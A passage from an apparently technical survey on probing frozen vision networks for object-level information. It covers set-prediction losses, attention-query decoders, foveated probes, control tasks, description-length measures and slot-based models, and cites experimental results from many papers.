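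The formula can give zero loss to a probe that hasn't separated the objects. If both predictions are (0, 0.5), each object gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the loss is zero, the same as for a perfect answer. For example, suppose the records contain only colour and class, and the scene has one blue ball and one red ball. A probe has zero loss if it outputs two balls, each with a 50% chance of being blue and a 50% chance of being red. The Hungarian loss with cross-entropy for these predictions would be 2 log 2, or 1.39. Asai's derivation also assumes that no two true objects are identical.

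Asai tested the loss on the 8-puzzle, a 3 × 3 board of sliding tiles, where two tiles always differ in both number and position and this kind of tie can't arise. A network compressed the set of nine tiles into one vector and then rebuilt it. These are the shares of sets it rebuilt correctly in the best of ten runs, with the inputs always in a fixed order:

| Loss | All tiles, fixed target order | All tiles, random target order | Some tiles missing, fixed target order | Some tiles missing, random target order |
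|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, place by place | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| Set Cross Entropy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Nearest prediction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The ordinary loss failed, as expected, when the order was random. When the order was consistent and some tiles were missing, it did better than both set losses, so an order that is the same in every scene is worth using.

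### The responsibility problem

None of these losses removes the responsibility problem described in the first section, where a numbered output must sometimes switch abruptly from one object to another. Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2019) proved in *FSPool* that any rule for turning sets of points into lists must sometimes make such a switch.

The proof uses only two points on opposite sides of a circle of radius 1. Rotating both by half a turn puts each where the other began. The set is the same as at the start, so the rule must give the same list. But if output 1 had followed its point smoothly, it would now be on the opposite side. The two outputs must therefore have swapped during the rotation, each jumping a distance of 2 in response to an arbitrarily small turn. The same argument applies to any two objects in a scene that can smoothly change places.

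The effect appeared even when the same researchers trained networks on a very simple task, compressing the corners of a regular polygon into a vector and rebuilding them, with only the polygon's rotation varying. A network with ordinary numbered outputs learned slowly and inaccurately with eight points or fewer. With 16, it output the same polygon for every input, whether it used the Hungarian or the Chamfer loss. Their alternative, which sorts each coordinate separately and later undoes the sorting, was nearly perfect up to 128 points. But it stores the order of the input set to undo the sorting, and a probe has no such order to store because it receives activations instead of a set of objects.

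Deep Set Prediction Networks, by the same three researchers, need only a vector as input. The idea is to start from a guess and repeatedly improve it until it agrees with the vector. It requires a set encoder g, a permutation-invariant network that turns any set of records into a vector. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute a vector z from the input. In a probe, z would come from the frozen activations.
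2. Start with a set of guesses Ŷ, which are the same for every input and which training has adjusted.
3. Compute the mismatch ‖g(Ŷ) − z‖², and move every guess a small step in the direction that reduces it. Repeat this ten times.
4. Compare the final set with the true set Y using the Hungarian or Chamfer loss, add 0.1 × ‖g(Y) − z‖², and adjust the weights by backpropagating through all ten steps.

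The extra term in step 4 makes the true set encode to a vector close to z. Without it, reducing the mismatch might lead to a wrong set. The gradient of a permutation-invariant function is permutation-equivariant, so step 3 applies the same rule to every guess, and no output has its own weights. The procedure always starts from the same guesses and produces a list, so the proof above still applies to it as a whole. However, repeated steps can turn small differences into large ones, which makes rapid switches easier to produce than in an ordinary network.

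Zhang and colleagues tested this on the CLEVR scenes, using 70,000 training images and a single vector of 512 numbers for each image. The target was each object's position, shape, colour, size and material. All models used the Hungarian loss. The first column below ignores position, and the second requires the predicted position to be within 0.5 units of the true one:

| Decoder | Average precision, attributes only | Average precision, attributes and position within 0.5 |
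|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Recurrent network | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Deep Set Prediction Network, 10 steps | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| Deep Set Prediction Network, 30 steps | 82.5 | 66.8 |

The last two rows are from a corrected run that applied the loss after every step. An ordinary set-valued probe could therefore score low because its outputs are numbered, even if the vector contains the whole scene. In one sample output, the ordinary network places a large sphere close to the right position but makes it green instead of purple.

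The gap was smaller when the models predicted only boxes. The 2020 comparison by Zhang and colleagues put several methods side by side. In the following table, which includes the baselines from the 2019 paper's corrected results, a box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least 50% or 90% of the area they cover together:

| Method | Training loss | Average precision at 50% | Average precision at 90% |
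|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Hungarian | 87.6 | 0.1 |
| C-DSPN | Chamfer | 67.7 | 7.4 |
| TSPN | Chamfer | 81.2 | 20.7 |
| Deep Set Prediction Network, 10 steps | Hungarian | 94.0 | 16.0 |
| Density estimation (the 2020 paper's method) | neither | 96.2 | 17.4 |

Hungarian training looks better at 50%, but the best result at 90% comes from a model trained with the Chamfer loss. The methods also differ in architecture, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. The digit experiment above is better evidence because it uses one model with two losses.

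These results are about predicting sets in general, not about probing. The image network was trained together with the decoder, so the vector it produced could adapt to the task, whereas the activations in a probing experiment are fixed. A Deep Set Prediction Network is also large for a probe. Its set encoder on CLEVR had two layers of 512 units that process every pair of objects, and a probe of that size may compute facts that the frozen network never represented.

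### Signs of trouble in training

**Duplicates** occur when several outputs describe the same object while another object has none. Carion and colleagues saw this in DETR after the first decoder layer, where the outputs had not yet exchanged information. Deleting near-identical boxes improved the predictions from that layer but slightly harmed those from the last layers, where it removed correct boxes. Without exchanging information, outputs can't be coordinated to describe different objects, even with a one-to-one loss. In a probe, duplicates may occur because the outputs lack this exchange or because the loss is Chamfer.

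**Pairings that flip between epochs.** Early in training, the predictions are all similar, so different pairings have nearly the same total cost. If the rows of the cost matrix are (5.0, 5.1) and (5.1, 5.0), for example, one pairing costs 10.0 and the other 10.2. Updates made for other scenes can easily reverse this difference, and training then pulls the same output towards one object in one epoch and another object in the next. One can detect this by recording which output each true object is paired with in a fixed set of scenes and counting the changes after every epoch.

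Researchers disagree about how much harm the flips do. *UniQ* (2025), a scene-graph model, notes that DETR needed 500 epochs where an older detector needed 12. It cites work that attributes this to unstable matching, as well as another explanation, that one-to-one pairing gives the model too few positive examples. *Hierarchical Neural Collapse Detection Transformer for Class Incremental Object Detection* (2025) measured the instability but left open how it affects convergence.

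Several recent papers try to make the pairing between outputs and objects more stable. *S23DR 2026* (2026), which predicts the edges of buildings, adds outputs during training that start from noisy copies of the true edges, so their correct pairing is already known. For each edge, the model learns to recover the edge from five slightly noisy copies and to answer "no object" for five noisier ones. The ordinary outputs can't access the copies, because the copies would reveal the true edges. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Intrinsic Geometry for Query-based Tiny and Oriented Object Detector*, found that the output paired with an object changed between successive stages of a decoder, and they smooth the matching costs with a moving average over the stages.

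*Beyond Hungarian* (Qiu, Li and Long, 2026) replaces the matching step with an attention module that learns which outputs should represent each true object, by putting more weight on pairs with a low matching cost. This cut the time for the step from 53 to 25 milliseconds and raised average precision after 20 epochs from 25.4 to 26.1. Precision rose by 4.2 points for large objects but fell by 0.5 for small ones. The overall gain is small and comes from one detector with 300 outputs. For a probe with ten outputs, the time saved would be negligible, so simpler measures are worth trying first.

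One of these is to repeat the training with different random starting weights. In *Learning the RoPEs* (2025), Hungarian matching was the only method tested that found objects far from the image centre, but some runs got stuck with poor results. The main networks were pretrained, so the random starting weights of the prediction heads were enough to cause this variation. The paper reports the best of three runs. In a probing study that compares layers, one unlucky run could make a layer appear to lack information, so the study should report the spread across runs alongside the best result.

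**Average objects.** The probe outputs a purplish object halfway between the red cube and the blue ball. This can happen when pairings flip, because training moves the output towards one object and then the other, so it settles between them. It also happens when the input doesn't determine the answer. The 2020 comparison included two such tasks. In one, networks received only a number of corners and had to output a regular polygon, whose rotation was random. In the other, they received only the name of a digit that people write in two ways and had to output the digit. The Hungarian loss gave plausible polygons but blended the two ways of writing a digit, while the Chamfer loss gave good digits but failed on polygons. The researchers scored polygons with the Hungarian loss and digits with the Chamfer loss, which favours each loss on the task where it did better, but the pictures show the same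 pattern.

A probe may therefore output an average object because the activations lack some information about the scene. If the activations encode that a ball is hidden behind one of two boxes but not which one, the probe minimizes squared error by placing the ball between them. Predicting probabilities over a set of locations would show both possibilities. To test whether the averages come from a fault in training instead, an experimenter can train the same probe on vectors known to contain the whole scene. If it still produces averages, the activations are not the cause.

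In one kind of training failure, most of the probe's outputs settle on "no object" or on a single default value. In the digit experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the ordinary networks often got stuck predicting an empty point at (0, 0) until the researchers added 1 to the number that marks a point as real, so that every output started as a real point. A probe with this fault finds few objects even when the activations contain information about many. Changing the starting value or the weight on the padding entries may fix this.

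## Reading objects from distributed activations with attention queries

An image transformer produces several hundred tokens per image, and only a few of them may contain information about a given object. A query decoder finds those tokens using attention, the same operation transformers use to move information between tokens.

### One query

Suppose the frozen network produces N tokens x₁ to x_N, each a vector of d numbers. The simplest query decoder has one learned vector q of the same length, called the query, and works in three steps:

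1. Score every token with sᵢ = q · xᵢ / √d. The score is high when the token points in a similar direction to q. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors.
2. Turn the scores into weights with softmax, αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). The weights are positive and add up to 1.
3. Compute the weighted average z = Σ αᵢxᵢ and pass it to a head, a linear map or small network that predicts the object's colour, class and position.

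If there are four tokens and the one on the blue ball scores 3 while the others score 0, the ball's token gets a weight of 0.87 and the others 0.04 each. The head then receives a vector close to the ball's token.

Training adjusts q and the head together using only prediction errors, so no one has to label where the ball is. The same q applies to every picture. If the object of interest depends on a question, a second learned map can compute q from the question.

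The attention weights also carry information about location. *Do Visual Grounding Decoders Need Feed-Forward Networks?* (Tomar, 2026) uses one query to find the object that a phrase describes. The query's weights form a 24 × 24 heat map, and the predicted box spans the shortest run of columns and the shortest run of rows that each contain 80% of the weight.

### What averaging does to a small object

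Averaging all the tokens is the special case in which every weight is 1/N. If the ball changes from blue to red, and this shifts M of the N tokens by Δ on average and leaves the rest unchanged, the average moves by only (M/N)Δ. Tomar's frozen network, SigLIP 2, has 576 tokens, so for a ball that covers a 2 × 2 block of patches, the average moves by Δ/144. If a query puts 0.9 of its weight on those four tokens, z moves by 0.9Δ, about 130 times as far. To get that much weight, the four tokens need scores about 7.2 higher than the rest.

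A linear probe could correct for the small shift by multiplying it by 144, but the other 572 tokens also differ from picture to picture. If each varied independently along the direction of Δ, with a standard deviation as large as Δ, their contribution to the average would have a standard deviation of √572/576 ≈ 0.042 times the size of Δ. That is six times the ball's contribution of 0.007. In real pictures, tokens that cover the same distracting object vary together, which makes this noise even larger.

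Averaging should therefore do little harm when little else varies, which fits a result from Kutluozen and colleagues. They probed DINOv3, an image network, on drawn scenes with four people and two small animals, where only these figures varied. Probes predicted the animals' positions with an R² of 0.91 from the average of the patch tokens and 0.87 from the network's own summary token. For the people, who were larger, the average did worse (0.77 against 0.89).

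### Foveated probes

*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) tests what averaging loses when a scene is crowded. It uses a frozen SigLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, which represents each image as 729 tokens of 1,152 numbers. Each synthetic picture contains one target, a circle or upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, and the probe has to name its colour and shape. Between 10 and 50 other objects surround the target. Some are lures, which have either the target's colour and a different shape, or one of the two target shapes and a colour that targets never have. The target is about 28 pixels wide and covers roughly 4 to 9 patches.

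The researchers compared four readouts: the average of all tokens, SigLIP's own summary vector, a single learned query (the "foveated" readout, named after the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision), and an oracle that averages only the tokens on the target. Each feeds a head with one hidden layer.

The main test uses pairs of pictures. In the second picture of a pair, the target has exchanged its colour, shape or both with other objects, so the scene contains the same number of red things and the same number of circles as before. The probe gets credit only if it is right about both pictures. These are the percentages of pairs it got right, including two further tasks:

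| Readout | Colour and shape | Shape only, all objects black | Colours in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | – | – | 2.3 |
| Summary vector | 3.2 | 53.6 | 3.8 |
| Average of all tokens | 3.5 | 58.9 | 4.3 |
| One query | 93.5 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Oracle | 99.3 | 97.9 | 33.0 |
| Chance | 2.8 | 25.0 | 1.0 |

The average scored much better than this on single pictures. It was right 65.7% of the time with 10 to 19 distractors and 44.8% with 40 or more, where chance is 16.7%. Accuracy rose by 28.4 points with three lures of the target's shape instead of one, and fell by 24.9 with three lures of the other target shape, so the probe was apparently relying on how many objects of each colour and shape the scene contained. The exchange leaves these counts unchanged, so a probe that relies on them gives the same answer before and after it, and that answer can't be right both times.

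Besides dilution, the exchange itself contributes to the failure. When two objects swap colours, their tokens change in opposite directions, and if each token records only its own colour and shape, the changes cancel in the average. In the task with black objects, the edit changes the target's shape in place, so nothing cancels, and the average did clearly better than chance. That task also has smaller targets and no lures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

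To examine the readouts without their heads, Michalkiewicz and colleagues defined a nuisance-to-signal ratio:

1. Rescale each coordinate of the readout vector to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training pictures.
2. Measure the signal S, the mean squared change per coordinate between the two pictures of a pair.
3. Measure the nuisance N, the variance per coordinate across pictures with the same target but different surroundings.
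4. Divide N by S.

For the average, the ratio rose from 7.0 with 10 to 19 distractors to 15.4 with 40 or more. For the single query, it stayed near 0.3, about the same as for the oracle. The expected squared difference between two random pictures is twice the variance, so using it in place of the variance would double all of these ratios. A probe may still succeed when the ratio is above 1, because all directions count equally in the ratio, while a trained head can ignore the directions in which the surroundings vary.

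Extra capacity is unlikely to explain the query's advantage. The query adds 1,152 parameters to a head that already has about 148,000, and results were similar with a linear head (2.8% for the average and 94.1% for the query). With two other frozen networks, CLIP and SigLIP 2, the query got 97.5% to 99.2% of pairs right, while neither the average nor the summary vector exceeded 8.7%.

For the photographs, each pair consists of two questions about the same picture, such as the colour of the upper animal and the colour of the lower one. A learned map computes the query from the question, whereas the average and the summary vector give the head the same representation of the picture for both questions. The query put most of its weight on about 5 of the 729 tokens and got four times as many pairs right as the average and the summary vector, but only about half as many as the oracle. It is unclear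 what the oracle's 33% measures, because the paper's main text describes averaging the tokens inside the object's box, whereas the appendix describes cropping the box out of the picture and enlarging it. If the box was cropped and enlarged, SigLIP received more detail about the object than was available in the query's tokens, so 33% is not a ceiling for the query.

### Many queries

A single query returns a single object, and the running example has four. Carion and colleagues gave DETR a decoder with N learned queries, which pass through six layers with the same structure. Each layer does three things:

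1. In self-attention, each query scores all the queries and adds a weighted average of their vectors to its own.
2. In cross-attention, each query scores the image tokens and adds a weighted average of those.
3. A small feed-forward network processes each query separately.

After the last layer, one shared head turns every query into an object description or "no object", and the matching loss from the previous section pairs these outputs with the true objects.

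The order of these steps explains why DETR produced duplicates after its first layer. The queries contain no information about the picture before the first cross-attention, so self-attention can't share which objects they have found until the second layer. Such a decoder therefore needs at least two layers to avoid duplicates. In DETR, average precision rose by 8.2 points between the first layer and the last.

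The queries must start with different values, because identical queries would stay identical. In DETR, each query came to specialise in certain regions and box sizes, but not in a class of object. DETR found all 24 giraffes in an artificial picture, although no training photograph contained more than 13.

DETR adds a position code to each image token, and removing these codes lowered average precision by 7.8 points. A probe for location may fail without such codes, because the later layers of a frozen network may no longer mark positions clearly. But if the experimenter adds them, the probe can get the ball's position from the code of any token it recognises as part of the ball. A correct position then shows that the network marks which tokens belong to the ball, but not whether it also encodes where the ball is.

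DETR also has layers of its own that let the image tokens exchange information before the decoder reads them. Removing these layers lowered DETR's score by 3.9 points, and Carion and colleagues suggest that they help to separate the objects. A probe should leave them out, because it is meant to test whether the frozen network has already separated the objects.

### When the decoder does the recognising

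The main objection to query decoders is that a strong one may recognise the objects by itself, so its success is weak evidence about the network. For example, *DINOv3* (2025) describes a detector with 100 million trainable parameters on top of a frozen network with 7 billion. The detector reached an average precision of 65.6 on COCO, a standard collection of photographs. By comparison, the whole of DETR, including the part that processes pixels, has 41 million parameters and reached 42.0. *Perception Encoder* (2025) uses Mask R-CNN, another full detector design, "as a probe". Such results show the frozen features are useful for detection, but a decoder of this size could have learned much of the task without them.

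Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that in the extreme case where the activations preserve all the information in the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. An experimenter therefore needs a small probe or a set of controls to show how much of the computation was done by the network rather than the probe.

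A probe may be large for its task even if it is much smaller than the network it reads. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) uses the same attention probe on every video network. The probe has 15.9 million parameters, which is about 5% of the size of the networks but nearly as many as the 17.8 million in the transformer of DETR, an object detector. Using the same probe throughout rules out probe size as the reason one network scored higher than another, but it doesn't show how much of any score came from the network rather than the probe.

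A probe does not need the key matrix W_K, which a standard attention layer multiplies by each token before scoring it. For a token x and a query q, the score (W_K x) · q equals x · (W_Kᵀq), and W_Kᵀq is a single vector that training could learn directly as the query. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) confirmed this on ImageNet, a photograph-labelling task, with the frozen network MAE. Removing the key matrix from a probe with one query changed accuracy from 71.8% to 71.7%. Twelve full-length queries without key matrices matched the 75.1% accuracy of a standard layer with twelve heads, using 1.36 million parameters instead of 1.95 million.

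The value matrix, which transforms the tokens before averaging, mattered more in that study, where accuracy fell from 75.1% to 72.1% without it. This is probably because, without the matrix, each of the twelve queries passed on only a twelfth of each token. In a probe with one object per query, the head can receive the whole average, so a linear head can absorb the value matrix, just as the query absorbs the key matrix.

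Tomar removed the feed-forward networks from a four-layer decoder, reducing its size from 4.74 to 2.64 million parameters. On FineCops-Ref, a test with complicated phrases, accuracy fell only from 27.5% to 27.0%. Eight attention-only layers, with as many parameters as the original decoder, recovered the lost accuracy. Pairing the phrases with the wrong images lowered accuracy by almost 49 points on an easier test, so the decoder was not just guessing typical positions. DETR lost 2.3 points of average precision without its feed-forward networks, but it had to learn its own image features. For a probe on frozen features, attention alone is a reasonable default.

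A readout that is too simple also misleads. *Attention, Please!* compared linear probes on a single summary vector with probes that had 32 queries. For MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches, accuracy rose from 67.7% with the linear probe to 75.6% with queries. For DINOv2, whose training also shapes a summary token, it rose only from 83.2% to 84.0%. The choice of readout also changed the ranking of networks, since BYOL scored higher than MAE with a linear probe (74.3% against 67.7%) but lower with queries (75.1% against 75.6%). *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) found a similar difference with a probe that learns the order in which to read patches. For DINOv2, this probe relied mostly on the summary token, whereas for MAE a learned order of patches was better than any fixed one.

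### The same probe on other inputs

Researchers can measure the decoder's own contribution directly by training the same decoder on activations from the network's earliest layers or from an untrained copy of the network.

**Raw pixels.** The experimenter cuts the picture into the same patches and uses each patch's pixel values as its token, with position codes. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours has 768 numbers, which is also the token length of many mid-sized vision transformers. If the decoder does as well on pixels as on the network's tokens, the network has not made the task any easier. In the Breakout experiment described earlier, this was true of the paddle but not of the ball.

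**Early layers.** The first step of a vision transformer, the patch embedding, is a linear function of the pixels in each patch, so it serves as a raw-pixel control. Its output is already a set of tokens, which is the format the probe needs. *Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs* (2026) trains a probe with four learned queries on the patch embedding of Qwen2.5-VL and at four later depths of the same vision encoder. If the probe does better at a later layer than on the patch embedding, the improvement is due to the processing in between.

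**An untrained network.** A network with the same design but random weights also mixes information between tokens, so it shows what the design achieves without learning. In the scenes with people and animals, Kutluozen and colleagues predicted the objects' positions with an average R² of 0.88 from the trained DINOv3 and 0.33 from an untrained copy. The untrained copy's score rose to 0.66 when they tuned the probe's penalty on large weights for that copy, because the earlier penalty had suppressed its weaker signals. Reusing probe settings tuned on the trained network will therefore exaggerate what training contributed. Before the tuning, the untrained copy scored 0.41 for people and 0.17 for the small animals, and the gap for the animals remained afterwards.

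The same researchers also predicted the activations from the positions, without the strong decoder. The positions explained 18% of the variance in the trained network's summary token and 2% in the untrained network's.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues show that averaging discards information that one query can recover from the tokens. They report no control with pixels or an untrained network, so their experiment doesn't show that SigLIP's training put the information there.

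### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang keep the activations and change the labels. They probed ELMo, a language network, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence, in training and testing alike. These tags have no pattern, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

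| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the control task. Shrinking its hidden layer made it more selective, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not.

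For a scene, the control could be an invented attribute. Each combination of colour and class is randomly assigned a "material", so that red cubes, for example, are always material 2, and the decoder has to predict the material of every object. The running example has only nine combinations, which would be too easy to memorise, so a dataset with 64 or more is better.

The random labels must be tied to something that recurs in the test data. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between examples. Its control probes perform at chance, while the real ones reach accuracies of 0.94 to 1.00. But labels shuffled this way can't carry over to new examples, so even an enormous probe would fail on them. The control can detect leaks between training and test data, but not a probe that has learned the task by itself. The same may be true of *Reasoning Theater* (2026), in which an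 attention probe predicted a language model's final answers with 88.0% accuracy, compared with 31.9% for a linear probe and 28.2% for the attention probe on random labels.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) ties the random labels to a state's position in a chain of reasoning, because its probes might use position as a shortcut. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so that a probe can learn only how often each label occurs there. All 50 probes beat the second control, by about 0.28 on average for Llama 3.1 8B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For pictures, one could shuffle the colour labels among objects at the same location in different scenes. A probe that relies on the upper object usually being blue would do as well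 on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solver for Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table, so the task measures a probe's ability to memorise, which may not be the ability that helps it learn the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the language model had random weights, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. This is also true of the invented materials, because a decoder can learn that red cubes are material 2 only if the tokens let it identify red cubes. A network that binds colour to class well would raise the control score and look less selective. Selectivity is therefore safer for choosing between probes on the same activations than for comparing networks.

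### Description length and probe size

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard the probe has to work. They calculate how many bits it would take to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. Their online code works as follows:

1. Send the labels of the first 0.1% of the examples at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
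2. Train a probe on these examples and use its predictions to encode the labels up to 0.2%. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
3. Retrain on everything sent so far, encode the next portion, and continue until all the labels have been sent.

If the activations present the labels in a simple form, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the total is small. A probe that has to work out the task itself needs many examples first, and the early ones are expensive. In the following results for ELMo, layer 0 represents each word without its context:

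| Layer | Accuracy, parts of speech | Accuracy, control task | Kilobits, parts of speech | Kilobits, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. Code length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. In another experiment on parts of speech, the trained network's first layer gave 97.8% accuracy and a code length of 192 kilobits, compared with 95.7% and 294 kilobits for a version with random weights. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe settings at layer 0. Accuracy misleadingly favoured the control task in eight of them, while code length never did.

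A probe that predicts a set has no code length of this kind, because its matching loss is not the negative log probability of the set. Plotting the probe's test score against the number of training scenes gives much the same information, since the online code length is closely related to the area under such a curve.

One can vary the size of the probe in the same way. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which probes robot-control networks for how much of a task remains, trains probes of increasing width on true and on shuffled labels and compares the gains. For a query decoder, one could vary the width and number of layers and plot the score against decoder size for each input: the chosen layer, the patch embedding and the untrained network. If the chosen layer already scores high with the smallest decoder and the others catch up only at large sizes, the network has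 largely separated the objects already. If all the curves rise together, the decoder is separating them. If the chosen layer's curve starts low but then rises well above the others, this suggests that the network's processing has helped, but that the decoder still has to assemble some of the object information from the tokens.

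## Probing models whose state is divided into object slots

Slot-based networks store a scene as a set of slots, each meant to hold one object. A probe for these networks can be much simpler than a query decoder, which has to find the objects among a network's tokens. The experimenter still has to work out which slot holds which object, and some slots hold part of an object, two objects or none.

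### Slot Attention

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced a widely used way of forming slots. It turns N image features, which are vectors from an image network with position codes added, into K slots:

1. Draw each slot's starting value at random. All slots use the same normal distribution, whose mean and spread training has adjusted.
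2. Score every feature against every slot with M(i, j) = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D, where k and q are learned linear maps to vectors of length D.
3. For each feature, apply softmax to its K scores, so that the slots' shares of that feature add up to 1.
4. For each slot, divide its shares by their sum over all features, and use the results as weights to average the features (after another learned linear map).
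5. Update each slot from its old value and this average, using a small recurrent network that all slots share.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, for three rounds in total.

Step 3 makes the slots compete for features. In a query decoder, the softmax runs over the tokens, so several queries can put their full weight on the same token. Suppose one feature is on the red cube and another is on the blue ball. The cube's feature scores 3 with slot 1 and 1 with slot 2, and the ball's feature scores 0 with both. If the slots were queries in such a decoder, both would put most of their weight on the cube (0.95 for slot 1 and 0.73 for slot 2). In Slot Attention, slot 1 gets 88% of the cube's feature, and the slots share the ball's feature equally. After step 4, slot 2 has a weight of 0.19 on the cube and 0.81 on the ball, although its score was higher for the cube than for the ball.

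Training needs no object labels. A decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask, which determines how much that slot contributes to each pixel, and the model learns to make the combined picture match the original. Locatello and colleagues compared the masks with the true objects using the adjusted Rand index, leaving out background pixels. The index checks, for every pair of pixels, whether both divisions of the picture put them in the same group, and rescales the result so that chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1. On CLEVR scenes with at most six objects, Slot Attention scored 0.988, while an ordinary network with numbered outputs in its place scored 0.604.

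The slots still mixed parts of several objects after the first round. They separated the objects from the second round on, so a probe should read the slots after the last round. Since every slot follows the same rule, the number of slots can also change after training. A model trained with seven slots still separated objects well when the researchers gave it 11 slots and scenes with up to ten objects.

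Locatello and colleagues also trained Slot Attention directly on object labels, but a probing experiment needs slots that formed without them.

### Predicting the next slots

SAVi, a version of Slot Attention for video, starts each frame's slots from those of the frame before. A slot-based world model adds a network that predicts the next slots from the slots so far and the agent's actions. Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues (2024), in *SOLD*, describe one for a simulated robot arm:

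Ẑₜ₊₁ = p(Z₀, …, Zₜ, a₀, …, aₜ)

Z is the set of all slots in one frame, and a is an action. The network p is a transformer with two kinds of attention. In one, each slot attends to its own past, and in the other, the slots of the same frame attend to each other, so that the block's next state can depend on the gripper. The training loss is the squared distance between the predicted slots and the slots the encoder extracts from the real frame, plus the squared error of the decoded picture. The model receives its own predictions as input for later frames, which trains it to handle errors in those predictions.

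SOLD's advantage was largest on tasks where the robot had to compare objects to find the one whose colour differed from the others. It succeeded in 74.6% of attempts on average, compared with 33.1% for DreamerV3, a leading world model that does not divide its state into objects, and 6.9% for a version of SOLD without slots. When the target was always red or the reddest object, the averages were 89.4% for SOLD, 81.7% for DreamerV3 and 55.1% for the version without slots.

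Other models differ mainly in how they take the action as input. *Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) adds a linear function of the action to the slots, then searches for actions that bring the predicted slots close to the slots of a goal picture. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) gives the transformer the action as an extra token.

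Training SOLD brings its predicted slots closer to the slots it encodes from real frames, so both should have the same format. One can therefore train a probe on the encoded slots and apply it unchanged to the predicted ones, as Xie and Alanwar did with the hidden ball in V-JEPA 2. Plotting the probe's score against the number of predicted steps shows how quickly the model's predictions of an object's colour or position get worse.

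### One head for every slot

The slots are interchangeable, so the probe uses the same head for all of them:

1. Freeze the model and extract the slots z₁ to z_K for each picture.
2. Apply one head f to every slot, which gives the records ŷₖ = f(zₖ).
3. Compute a cost for every combination of slot and true object, and find the cheapest pairing with the Hungarian algorithm.
4. Train f to reduce the errors of the paired records, then repeat the pairing on test pictures to score it.

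Two choices are common for the cost in step 3. Mask matching uses the overlap between the slot's mask and the object's true outline, and loss matching uses the head's prediction error.

Mask matching and loss matching can give opposite results. Suppose slot 1's mask covers the red cube, but the head predicts "blue ball" from that slot, and slot 2's mask covers the blue ball, but the head predicts "red cube". Both predictions count as wrong under mask matching and right under loss matching. Loss matching is enough to show that the slots together contain correct descriptions of the objects, but mask matching is needed to show that each slot describes the object its mask covers.

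Loss matching can also inflate a model's score, because it chooses the pairing of slots and objects that best fits the correct answers. Suppose a scene has one red and one blue object, and the head guesses the colour of each slot by tossing a coin. With two slots, mask matching gives an expected accuracy of 50%. Loss matching gives 75%, because it counts both guesses as right whenever they differ. With four slots it gives 94%, since the pairing needs only one "red" and one "blue" among four guesses. The head could produce such guesses even from slots that contained only their random starting values. Lucky guesses raise the score less when records have more attributes, because a single pairing has to fit all of them.

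Mask matching requires the true outlines, which are easy to get from a simulator but hard to get for photographs. It also penalises a model for poor masks even if its slots contain the right colours and shapes. Where outlines are available, it is best to report scores from both mask matching and loss matching. A much higher score with loss matching means that the descriptions are in the wrong slots, the masks are bad or the pairing fitted well by chance.

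### A large comparison from 2022

Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, applied this procedure to 200 slot-based models and, for comparison, 50 variational autoencoders, which compress the whole picture into one flat vector. They trained each of four slot-based designs (MONet, GENESIS, Slot Attention and SPACE) ten times on each of five sets of synthetic pictures, using different random seeds. They trained each of two autoencoder designs five times on each set.

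The heads were a linear map and networks with one to three hidden layers of 256 units. Each head was trained on 10,000 pictures and tested on 2,000 others. One of the five datasets has outlines but no attribute labels, so the probing results come from the other four. For the flat models, the head took the whole vector and output all the objects' records at once.

Heads on slots predicted most attributes well and generally did better than heads on flat vectors. The flat vectors contained some of the same information, but it was harder to extract. On Tetrominoes, a dataset of Tetris pieces, a linear head on the flat vector predicted shape no better than a constant guess, but heads with one or two hidden layers did fairly well. A linear head on Slot Attention's slots predicted shape perfectly.

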